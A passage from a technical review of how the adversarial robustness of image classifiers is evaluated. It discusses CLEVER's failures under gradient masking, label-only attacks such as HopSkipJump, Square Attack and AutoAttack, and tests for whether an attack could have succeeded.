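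Between the edges of the steps, $h$ is constant and the gradient of $f$ is zero. A random sample lands exactly on an edge with probability zero, so all 512,000 gradients that CLEVER samples are zero. Its estimate of $L$ is therefore also zero. The ratio $g(x)/L$ is then infinite, and software that caps the score returns the sampling radius $R$. With $R = 5$, an image at distance 0.2 from the boundary gets a score of 5.

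The staircase does not contradict the theorem behind CLEVER, which covers only Lipschitz continuous functions, meaning those whose rate of change never exceeds some finite $L$. The staircase jumps at its edges, so it has no finite $L$. Treating $L$ as infinite gives a lower bound of zero on the distance to the decision boundary, which is correct but useless. CLEVER's sampled estimate of $L$ is too low, so it overstates the distance.

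### Narrow ramps

Goodfellow brings the example within the theorem by replacing each jump with a linear ramp that takes up a fraction $\delta$ of the step's width. The function climbs the same height over this fraction of the distance, so its slope on the ramp is $1/\delta$, which is finite, as the theorem requires. A randomly sampled coordinate lands on a flat part with probability $1 - \delta$, so for any fixed number of samples, a small enough $\delta$ makes it very unlikely that CLEVER samples a nonzero gradient.

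The argument is correct, but $\delta$ has to be tiny because any coordinate of any sample could land on a ramp. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 512,000 samples contain about 401 million coordinates, so the expected number on a ramp is below one only if $\delta$ is below about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. With 3072 inputs, the limit is $6.4 \times 10^{-10}$. The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration take up a fifth of each step. At that width, a sample with 784 coordinates misses every ramp with probability $0.8^{784}$, or about $10^{-76}$.

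A sample that does land on a ramp has a very large gradient, because the ramp multiplies the slope of $g$ by $1/\delta$. The table shows the effect for a linear margin with 784 equal weights, using the largest sampled $\ell_2$ gradient as the estimate of $L$. The last two columns ignore the cap and give the score and the true Lipschitz bound as multiples of their values without the staircase.

| Ramp width $\delta$ | Expected coordinates on a ramp | Score | True bound |
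|---|---|---|---|
| $1/5$ | 80 million | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 400,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 400 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.04 | infinite in 96% of runs | $10^{-10}$ |

The ramps therefore lower the score at every width except the smallest, making the network look more fragile than it is. The real distance hardly changes at any width, because rounding to 255 steps moves a 784-pixel image by at most $\sqrt{784}/255 \approx 0.11$ in $\ell_2$. For a linear margin, the distance changes by no more than that. The true bound stays valid because a larger $L$ can only reduce it. But if the bound was 0.7 without the staircase, ramps of width $10^{-10}$ reduce it to $7 \times 10^{-11}$, which is too small to rule out any perturbation of practical interest.

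Ramps narrow enough to make CLEVER fail also need more than ordinary 32-bit precision. With $c = 255$, a ramp of relative width $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ is about $10^{-11}$ wide, while neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The ramp would fall between two numbers and become a jump again. This makes the ramp version a weaker practical example, but it doesn't affect the plain staircase, which a defence applies when it reduces the number of brightness levels.

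### Finite precision and silent failure

Goodfellow also argues more generally that the conditions of CLEVER's theory never hold in practice, because a computer stores only finitely many values, so any function it evaluates is either constant or changes in jumps. In his guide to the code, Zhang calls Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable" and this argument incorrect. His reason is that software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation and does not measure jumps in the output.

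The reply is convincing about ordinary rounding. Rounding makes the stored values of $t^2$ form tiny steps, but automatic differentiation uses the formula $2t$ and returns a slope of 6 at $t = 3$. The steps are also usually far too small to affect the distance to the decision boundary.

Goodfellow's example of saturated sigmoid units is harder to answer, because automatic differentiation propagates any slope that has rounded to zero. Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER avoids this saturation because it uses logits, but using logits avoids saturation only in the softmax, not in units inside the network. They claim that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", and a slope that rounds to zero is such a failure.

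According to Goodfellow, the greater danger is that CLEVER fails silently. A user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradient has disappeared. This somewhat overstates the problem for the pure staircase, because a user who looks at the gradients will easily notice that all half a million are exactly zero.

A partial loss of gradient is much harder to notice because none of the sampled gradients is zero. For example, applying a very fine staircase to only $x_2$ in the earlier margin $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ makes every sampled gradient $(3, 0)$. At the point $(3, 4)$, the score with a large enough $R$ is then $20/3 \approx 6.7$, although the true distance is still about 4. A gradient attack would not expose the error, because it changes only $x_1$ and finds an adversarial example at a distance of about 6.7, which matches the score.

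### The developers' reply

Weng and colleagues also argue that random sampling protects CLEVER from gradient masking close to the image. This is plausible if training has flattened the loss only there, because CLEVER keeps the largest gradient and so needs only some of the samples to fall outside the flattened region. But a staircase is flat throughout the ball, so sampling more widely does not find a larger gradient.

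For known layers of this kind, the reply uses BPDA with the identity function. CLEVER then draws a point $x$ from the ball and records the length of the gradient of $g$ at $h(x)$.

They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, using 100 random images (minus those the network misclassified) and 200 batches of 1,024 samples. One transformation reduced each colour channel from eight bits to three by setting the lower bits to zero. The other was JPEG compression at quality 75. These are the average $\ell_2$ scores:

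| Target class | Carlini–Wagner distance | Score without transformation | Score with 3-bit reduction | Score with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.661 | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%. Weng and colleagues conclude that neither transformation makes the model intrinsically more robust and that their results resolve Goodfellow's concerns. The released code has offered BPDA since August 2018, and Zhang tells users to expect roughly the same score with or without a transformation.

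The experiment confirms that BPDA prevents a known staircase from inflating the score. But this outcome was almost certain in advance, because BPDA takes its gradients from the underlying network at slightly altered images, and Weng and colleagues say they expected little change. They report only one attack distance per target class, with no separate figures for the transformed networks, so the results don't show whether the new scores are below the distances an attack on those networks would find.

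### Which classifier the modified score describes

With BPDA, CLEVER estimates the robustness of the underlying network. A user who deploys the network with the rounding step needs the minimal distance for the complete classifier, which can be larger or smaller than the network's alone.

Suppose the input is $t = 0$, the margin is $g(t) = 0.3 - t$, and a preprocessing step rounds $t$ to the nearest whole number. The boundary would be at 0.3 without rounding, but the rounded value stays at 0 until $t = 0.5$, so the full classifier's distance is 0.5. The BPDA score is 0.3, which underestimates this distance but is still a valid lower bound.

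The error has the opposite sign in the earlier example of $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ with rounded coordinates. The BPDA score at $(3, 4)$ is 4, but the complete classifier changes class at distance 3.54. The score is 13% too high even though the margin is linear and the estimate of $L$ is exact.

The 3-bit reduction in the DenseNet experiment could cause a much larger error. It leaves a colour value of 96 unchanged but turns anything just below 96 into 64. An attacker who can make arbitrarily small changes could lower a value of 96 slightly, and the network would receive an input lower by $32/255$, or about 0.125. One level in 32 is on such an edge, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 4,700 of these values if the levels are evenly spread.

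If the margin were linear, with normally distributed weights and a distance of 0.206, lowering only those of these values that reduce the margin when lowered would reduce it by nearly three times the amount needed to change the class. The complete classifier's distance would then be almost zero, while the estimate from the score is about 0.1. A DenseNet is not linear, so this calculation shows only that the score could have been far too high.

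BPDA is also less reliable in CLEVER than in an attack, because CLEVER produces no adversarial example to check on the real model. Many attacks need only the gradient's direction, whereas CLEVER uses only its length. If a preprocessing step triples an image's contrast before rounding it, replacing that step with the identity leaves the gradient's direction unchanged but makes it three times too short, so the score is three times too high.

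A smooth substitute with slope 3 would correct this, but the user has to know that the layer exists and what it does. CLEVER with BPDA therefore works best when the masking layer is known and changes its input very little. It does not detect a layer the user has overlooked.

### Tests against attacks on CIFAR-10

Siedel and colleagues compared CLEVER with attacks on three networks: their standard CIFAR-10 network, a network they had trained on randomly altered images (including images with random noise), and an adversarially trained network from other researchers. For each of 500 images, they took the smaller of the distances that two attacks found, then computed the CLEVER score for the images that the network classified correctly. They set CLEVER's sampling radius to the largest attack distance among all the images.

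The table gives the share of invalid scores, meaning those above the attack distance, in $\ell_2$ for different numbers of samples:

| Network | Mean attack distance | Mean score, 512,000 samples | Invalid, 25 samples | Invalid, 200 samples | Invalid, 5,000 samples | Invalid, 512,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.146 | 0.090 | 37.29% | 26.27% | 20.34% | 15.25% |
| Noise-trained | 0.305 | 0.161 | 36.38% | 25.78% | 18.50% | 17.46% |
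| Adversarially trained | 1.778 | 0.402 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 13.88% |

As in the original ImageNet tests, these are minimum error rates. More samples bring diminishing returns. For the noise-trained network, going from 5,000 to 512,000 samples increased the running time from 3.2 to 32.5 hours but lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

In $\ell_\infty$, about 15% of the scores for the standard network were invalid, compared with 54% for the noise-trained one. The noise-trained network's mean score was 0.0128, above its mean attack distance of 0.0102. Such errors distort comparisons between networks. Noise training doubled the mean attack distance but tripled the mean score, from 0.0042 to 0.0128.

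In $\ell_1$, CLEVER erred in the other direction. The standard network had a mean score of 0.18 and a mean attack distance of 3.66, and many individual scores were zero. These scores may be valid lower bounds, but they are too loose to be informative.

Siedel and colleagues suggest that training on random noise made the second network robust to random perturbations without making it smooth. CLEVER draws its samples at random, so it would mostly measure the gentle slopes that such training produces and miss steep ones in other directions. Siedel and colleagues did not check this by measuring the slopes along the adversarial directions. Their sampling radius may also explain the result, since it puts most samples for the less robust images well beyond the boundary. They propose using each image's attack distance as the radius instead.

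They cite Goodfellow's note for the mechanism, but neither explanation requires gradient masking. These networks have no staircase, and PGD, which follows their gradients, found close adversarial examples.

### Tests against exact Lipschitz constants

Comparing a score with an attack's distance can reveal an invalid bound, but not how accurately CLEVER estimated $L$. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) measured that accuracy directly in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. Their method, LipMIP, searches for the largest gradient by solving an optimisation problem in which each unit is either on or off. An ordinary solver can find the exact maximum, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. The method is therefore practical only for small networks.

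They trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 units to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and computed $L$ within $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.1. With the full 512,000 samples, CLEVER's estimate of $L$ was on average 37% too low. An error of that size makes the ratio $g(x)/L$ about 59% too high. The score may still be below the true distance, because the exact Lipschitz bound is often well below it. But the error removes much of that safety margin, and it occurred in ordinary networks without any defence.

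The extreme value fit added little accuracy. Taking the largest gradient among 1,000 random points gave an estimate of $L$ that was 42% too low. CLEVER used over 500 times as many samples and fitted a curve to them, but its error was only five percentage points smaller. On networks with ten inputs trained on artificial data, the largest of 1,000 gradients was 33% too low, while CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, which makes the score too low and is therefore the safer error. The direction of the error depends on the network and the region, so a user who has only the CLEVER score cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

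Jordan and Dimakis also proved that this difficulty extends beyond sampling. Under a widely used assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a close approximation of $L$ for every ReLU network in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. For any such algorithm, the worst-case error factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. An efficient method may still be accurate on many networks, but that does not guarantee its accuracy on others.

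### Uses of CLEVER in 2025 and 2026

CLEVER remains in use, but some recent papers describe it incorrectly. *RDI* (2025), which proposes another robustness metric, lists CLEVER among certified methods that provide provable lower bounds, although the score is only an estimate. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* gives the correct ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant but calls it an upper bound on the size of an adversarial perturbation, when it is a lower bound.

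Other papers calculate CLEVER differently. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses it as a comparison metric for four image classifiers, with a radius of 0.1 and 100 samples per image. In the CIFAR-10 tests, more than a third of the scores were invalid with 25 samples and about a quarter with 200. Those rates may not hold for other networks or another radius, but the largest gradient among 100 samples is unlikely to be close to the true maximum. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports an average distance as a CLEVER score and takes a low value to mean that a class's samples cluster tightly. This number is not comparable with the original score, because samples can cluster tightly and still be far from the decision boundary.

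Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, call CLEVER "reliable and well-established" but do not use it to measure robustness. They adapt it to predict how many steps an attack will need to make an object detector miss a pedestrian. Their version, Quad-CLEVER, replaces the samples with one gradient and one measurement of curvature at the original image. If $b$ is the gradient's length and $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of steepest descent, the estimated distance is

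$$\frac{2g(x)}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa\, g(x)}}.$$

For $g(t) = 2 - t - t^2$ at $t = 0$, the margin is 2, $b = 1$ and $\kappa = -2$. The formula gives $4/(1 + 3) = 1$, which is the true distance.

Xu and colleagues found that the estimate correlated with how much effort several attacks needed. Using it to give harder images more steps raised the success rate by up to 5.78% on one driving dataset. They do not present the estimate as a certified distance, and it would be a poor one when gradients are misleading. In the earlier example of a network that had learned to mislead FGSM, the gradient at the input pointed away from a boundary at distance 0.5. Quad-CLEVER would follow that gradient in the wrong direction and return 1, the same distance a gradient attack found. CLEVER's original sampling could have included the steep slopes on the other side of the input, but Quad-CLEVER uses only the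 gradient and curvature at the input.

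## Attacks that do not rely on one gradient: label-only search and AutoAttack

Gradient attacks, CLEVER and Quad-CLEVER can all give the same wrong distance if a network's gradients distort their results in the same way. A search that uses only the network's outputs does not depend on those gradients. Label-only attacks, also called decision-based attacks, use only the predicted class, while score-based attacks also use the logits or probabilities. Both kinds of attack, like gradient attacks, give upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary.

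Trying random directions from the original image is impractical when the input dimension $d$ is high, because the distance to the boundary along a random direction is typically about $\sqrt{d}$ times the minimal distance. Label-only attacks instead start from a misclassified input far from the original and use each new label to decide where to search next.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which walks along the boundary while moving gradually inwards:

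1. Draw an image of random pixels, and redraw it until the network assigns it a different class from the original image.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image unchanged.
3. If the network still misclassifies the point, move it slightly towards the original image.
4. Keep the new point if the network misclassifies it, and otherwise go back to the previous one. Return to step 2.

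Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary is too curved for steps of that length, and the attack shortens them. The attack has converged when the length of the inward steps is close to zero.

The Boundary Attack's distances were close to those of gradient attacks. On MNIST, its median $\ell_2$ distance was 28% longer than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. On three ImageNet networks it was 12% to 24% longer than DeepFool's, and on CIFAR-10 it was 2% shorter. DeepFool's distances can be far from minimal, so matching them is weak evidence that a distance is near the minimum. The Boundary Attack also took much more computation, averaging 1.2 million forward passes per image on ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Ten runs on the same image ended at two different boundary points at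 similar distances, so the attack can end at a point that isn't the nearest.

The Boundary Attack still worked on distilled networks, where FGSM failed completely. The median distance it found was 8% longer on the distilled MNIST network than on the ordinary one, and 52% longer on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call these distances fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack had shown the same pattern, so distillation plausibly did move the CIFAR-10 boundary somewhat.

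Label-only attacks can also test systems whose gradients are unavailable. Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai services, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name that each service returned. Some perturbations were as small as those on the ImageNet networks, but most were about 100 to 300 times as large per pixel. The distances alone cannot show whether the services were more robust or the search stopped too far from the original images.

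### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that returns to the original class, although such a step also helps to locate the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the labels on both sides to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. Bisect the line between the current misclassified point and the original image until the point is very close to the boundary.
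2. Classify many random neighbours of this point and estimate the normal from their labels.
3. Step along the estimated normal into the misclassified region. In round $t$, the attack first tries a step of $D/\sqrt{t}$, where $D$ is the current distance to the original image, and halves it until the network misclassifies the new point.

Suppose the original input is at the origin and the boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 20$, as in the SuperDeepFool example. Suppose also that the search has reached the boundary at $(4, 2)$, which is 4.47 from the origin. If the estimated normal is exact, the step leads to $(6.68, 5.58)$, and bisecting back towards the origin finds a boundary point at distance 4.11. The next round reduces the distance to 4.04, close to the true distance of 4.

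Chen and colleagues proved that the attack converges to a point where the perturbation is parallel to the boundary's normal, if there are two classes, the margin function is smooth and the attack uses the true normal instead of an estimate. The nearest boundary point meets this condition, but more distant points can too, so even this idealised version may not find the minimal distance. DeepFool's perturbations often fail to meet the condition.

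### How the error depends on queries and dimension

Let $x_t$ be the boundary point and $u_1, \dots, u_B$ random directions of length 1. The estimate is

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where $\delta$ is the distance to each neighbour, and $\phi$ is 1 if the network misclassifies the neighbour and $-1$ if it assigns the original class. Directions that lead into the misclassified region count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly along the normal.

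For a flat boundary, the size of the error follows from the geometry of random directions. Each term has an average component of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ along the normal. The rest of it, of length almost 1, is random, and averaging $B$ terms reduces this part to about $1/\sqrt{B}$. The angle $\theta$ between the estimate and the normal therefore satisfies

$$\tan\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi d}{2B}}.$$

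To keep the same accuracy, the number of neighbours has to grow in proportion to the dimension. Once the angle is small, halving it takes four times as many queries. These are the cosines that the formula gives for input sizes typical of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

| Neighbours | $d = 784$ | $d = 3072$ | $d = 150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 650 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
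| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

Even a poor estimate of the normal is much better than a random direction. In 3072 dimensions, an estimate from 100 neighbours is about 82 degrees from the normal, but searching straight along it would overestimate the distance by a factor of 7, compared with 55 or more for a typical random direction.

Curvature adds an error that more neighbours cannot remove. If the gradient of the margin function changes at a rate of at most $L$, Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the average estimate and the normal is at least

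$$1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2^2}.$$

For this bound to stay useful as $d$ grows, $\delta$ must shrink in proportion to $1/d$. But if $\delta$ is too small, the neighbours may all fall on the same side of the boundary, because bisection never lands exactly on it. *PopSkipJump* (2021) lists settings for the $\ell_2$ version that balance the two requirements. Bisection stops within $D/d^{3/2}$ of the boundary, and the neighbours are at distance $D/d$. In 3072 dimensions, reaching this tolerance takes about 18 labels. Stepping to a typical neighbour changes the distance to a flat boundary by about as much as the tolerance, so at worst about 84% of neighbours lie on one side. Chen and colleagues correct for the imbalance by subtracting the average label from each label, which reduces the estimate's variance when the imbalance is large.

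With neighbours this close, a label-only attack can make the same error as a gradient attack. In the earlier sawtooth example, the teeth were 0.001 units wide and tilted the gradient by 60 degrees. With $D = 1$, a typical neighbour is only about 0.000006 units away along the sawtooth's direction. Nearly all the neighbours are on the same tooth, so their labels give the tilt of that tooth instead of the boundary's overall direction. Neighbours at distance 1 would typically be about 18 teeth away and would average out the tilt. A label-only attack avoids errors in computing gradients, but at its default settings, fine structure in the boundary can still distort its estimate of the boundary's direction.

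### What too few queries do to the distance

Chen and colleagues compared median $\ell_2$ distances after different numbers of queries, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet:

| Attack | Queries | MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1,000 | 6.14 | 2.78 | 36.86 |
| Boundary Attack | 5,000 | 5.45 | 2.34 | 31.95 |
| Boundary Attack | 20,000 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.71 |
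| HopSkipJump | 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.56 | 9.75 |
| HopSkipJump | 5,000 | 1.67 | 0.21 | 2.30 |
| HopSkipJump | 20,000 | 1.48 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump is far more efficient, but its distances still depend heavily on the query limit. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 20,000 queries reduced its median distance by 40% on MNIST, 77% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. On ImageNet it had not converged after 25,000 queries. The reductions were larger for datasets with higher-dimensional inputs, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the smoothness of the boundary also matters.

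The attack uses $100\sqrt{t}$ neighbours in round $t$, so 20,000 queries are enough for about 43 rounds, the last with about 650 neighbours. The formula above implies that the last estimate would have a cosine of about 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.05 on ImageNet. The attack can still make progress because the random errors of different rounds partly cancel.

Targeted attacks need even more queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance to a randomly chosen wrong class was 10.95 after 20,000 queries, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack reached an average of 0.96. If masked gradients had caused a gradient attack to overestimate the distance as 5 on such a network, HopSkipJump's larger result would not have revealed the error.

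### Comparing the result with a gradient attack's

If a label-only attack finds a smaller distance than a gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed a closer boundary point, but gradient masking may not be the reason. Siedel and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and small-step PGD in $\ell_\infty$ against their standard CIFAR-10 network on 20 images. PGD found smaller distances on average, but HopSkipJump found closer adversarial examples for some images, even though the network had no defence. A large difference across most images is much better evidence of masking than a small difference on a few.

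Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on three defended MNIST models. Against a distilled network, it succeeded within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Against an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, it succeeded on 11.0% with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for an iterated version of FGSM. This lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy from about 91% to 87.58%. Mądry and colleagues had already reported 89% against their strongest attacks, so most of the difference is probably due to a weak gradient attack, not masking.

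The third model used region-based classification, which takes a majority vote over random points around the input. Its labels can vary between queries near the boundary, and one misleading label can permanently send a bisection into the wrong half of the interval. HopSkipJump's convergence became unstable, so Chen and colleagues stopped the bisection much earlier, at 0.01 of the interval. The attack then performed about as well as BPDA with 10,000 to 50,000 queries. Chen and colleagues also warn that a system could resist label-only attacks by limiting queries near the boundary or by returning "unknown" for uncertain inputs. Either defense could increase the measured distance without making the underlying network more robust.

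### Square Attack

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and others introduced in 2019, uses the network's scores but no gradients, and limits the perturbation to a fixed size. The $\ell_\infty$ version starts with vertical stripes that change pixels by the maximum allowed amount, then repeatedly picks a square region at random and changes the perturbation inside it. It keeps changes that reduce the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. The squares become smaller as the search proceeds.

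Square Attack compares the scores of whole candidate images, so it does not depend on the slope at any one point. In the earlier one-dimensional example of a network that had learned to mislead FGSM, PGD moves left when it starts at the input and misses the boundary on the right. With the same budget of 0.6, a random search that tries both ends of the range finds a margin of $-0.56$ on the right and succeeds immediately.

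Square Attack makes progress in high dimension because it keeps each small improvement and builds on it, whereas a random direction has to reach the boundary on its own. It needs scores precise enough to rank two candidates. If a service returns only probabilities rounded to 1 and 0, every candidate gets the same score until one crosses the boundary. A label-only attack could still work in that case because it starts on the misclassified side.

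Like PGD, Square Attack measures distance only if a researcher repeats it at several perturbation budgets. With more queries, a failed Square Attack might have succeeded, just as HopSkipJump might have found a smaller distance.

### Boundary distances in subspaces

Bisection along many directions can also map the boundary around an image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used it in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* to find how many different directions lead to a nearby boundary. They studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images on a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, each in an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version.

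For each image, their procedure was:

1. Find the shortest perturbation that changes the class, using an optimiser that balances perturbation size against the cross-entropy loss and keeps pixels in their valid range.
2. Search again for the shortest such perturbation at right angles to all those already found, and repeat until there are 50.
3. Take the subspace spanned by the first $m$ perturbations, draw 100 random directions within it, and locate the boundary along each by bisection.

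Step 1 relies on the network's gradients, while step 3 needs only labels. All the distances are upper bounds, as Paiton and colleagues acknowledge.

The distance to the boundary increased with the dimension of the subspace, but less than proportionally, and most of the increase came in the first few dimensions. Paiton and colleagues also report accuracy when an attacker may use only one of the perturbation directions, up to a given length. Dividing by accuracy without an attack gives the number of the 100 images whose boundary was farther away than that length:

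| Training | Length | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 54 | 66 | 83 | 88 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 72 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 40 | 60 | 72 | 81 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 19 |

On the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth direction still changed the class of 89 images. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close throughout a large, continuous subspace, which contradicts the view that adversarial examples are isolated points. If there were a single flat boundary and the first perturbation were exactly perpendicular to it, every later direction would run parallel to the boundary and never meet it. With ten classes there are nine rival boundaries, but the optimiser found 50 directions for every image, so curvature is probably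 part of the explanation.

An inaccurate search could also contribute. If the first perturbation is not aligned with the true normal, later perturbations can use the remaining component of the normal to reach the same boundary. The reported growth may also be slower than the true growth, because Paiton and colleagues excluded directions whose boundary point had invalid pixel values, and distant boundary points are more likely to be invalid. For the ordinarily trained network, this removed up to 60% of the directions in some subspaces.

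The result suggests that an attack can miss the best direction and still find others nearly as good, as long as something guides it towards this subspace. Random search in the full space would still work poorly, because a random direction in 3072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace. On a network with masked gradients, the optimiser in step 1 could lose its guidance towards the subspace and overestimate all the later distances.

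### AutoAttack

Running one gradient attack and one gradient-free attack still leaves the researcher to choose step sizes, losses and query limits, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. Each component covers a different cause of failure:

| Component | What it uses | Failure it guards against |
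|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | gradients | a badly chosen step size |
| APGD with the DLR loss | gradients of logit differences | saturated or rescaled outputs |
| FAB | gradients of the margins | reliance on maximising a loss within the budget |
| Square Attack | scores only | gradients that point the wrong way or vanish |

APGD shortens its steps when progress stalls and resumes from the best point it has found. The standard version of AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy at one budget and in one norm, and does not give the distance to the decision boundary.

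Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models from published papers. According to Talluri, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Both poorly tuned attacks and obfuscated gradients caused these drops, so a large drop does not prove that a model masked its gradients.

The unstable TRADES network from Li and colleagues shows why combining the attacks matters. Square Attack revealed most of PGD's overestimate of robustness, but the gradient attacks fooled the network on some images where Square Attack had failed.

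Three of AutoAttack's four components use the model's gradients. If those gradients are useless, the evaluation depends almost entirely on Square Attack, which by default makes 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy on ordinary differentiable models. Talluri cites work on imbalanced gradients, where the gradient of one part of the loss outweighs the rest. Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for this problem, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

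### RobustBench and unreliable evaluations

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and others launched in 2020, uses AutoAttack to compare models at fixed perturbation sizes, such as 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10. A common test prevents researchers from choosing an attack that makes their own defence look stronger than it is, but it also encourages defences that happen to resist AutoAttack's four attacks.

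The leaderboard's original rules therefore exclude three kinds of model: those whose gradients are generally zero, those whose predictions are random, and those that run an optimisation loop when they classify an input, such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. AutoAttack is more reliable on the remaining models, but the rules leave out many of the defences that most need testing.

AutoAttack also issues warnings, for example when Square Attack finds adversarial examples for images that survived the gradient attacks. RobustBench can mark such an evaluation as potentially unreliable. It can also list a lower accuracy, but only after someone has built a stronger adaptive attack, designed for that particular model.

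Automatic screening might find suspicious models sooner. Talluri reports that 92% of the RobustBench configurations that the AUTO-ART package flagged did have masked gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many masked models the package missed.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 defence shows how a high AutoAttack score can overstate robustness. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions as input. It also makes predictions from intermediate layers and combines them with a ranking-based rule similar to taking a median. They reported high robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Perturbations computed from the model's gradients also looked like the target class to people, which seemed to be evidence that the gradients were meaningful.

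Both the random noise and the ranking rule can make gradients less useful. A gradient through a median passes only through the prediction that is currently in the middle. If three predictions have margins of 1, 2 and 3, the gradient gives only a direction for lowering the margin of 2. Once that margin falls below 1, the prediction with a margin of 1 is in the middle, and the attack has to start lowering that one instead. Noise changes the order from one run to the next, so successive steps may work on different predictions and partly undo one another.

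Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the defence and found severe gradient masking caused by its randomness and its way of combining predictions. Standard adaptive attack techniques, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, reduced robust accuracy from 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100. The gradients had produced recognisable images but had not led AutoAttack to adversarial examples within the budget, so recognisable images do not show that an attack can use the gradients.

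## Testing whether an attack could have found the boundary

AutoAttack's high score for that ensemble went uncorrected until other researchers built a stronger attack. Researchers can also test an evaluation directly by giving the attack a problem with a known answer, monitoring its run for known faults, or comparing the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss. They developed such tests partly because written advice had little effect. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) reviewed best practices for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), evaluations of 13 defences published after that advice still overestimated their robustness.

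### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove the ambiguity of a failed attack by altering the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. Their binarization test has five steps for each test image:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more points exactly at its limit.
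2. Run the image and all these points through the defended network, and record the features, which are the numbers that reach its last layer.
3. Train a new linear last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the limit points in another. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, because some attacks fail on very large or very small logits.
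5. Run the original attack on this two-class network and record whether it finds a point within the budget that belongs to the second class.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The test leaves every layer before the last unchanged, so if the defence makes gradients misleading in those layers, the attack faces the same difficulty as it does on the original classifier.

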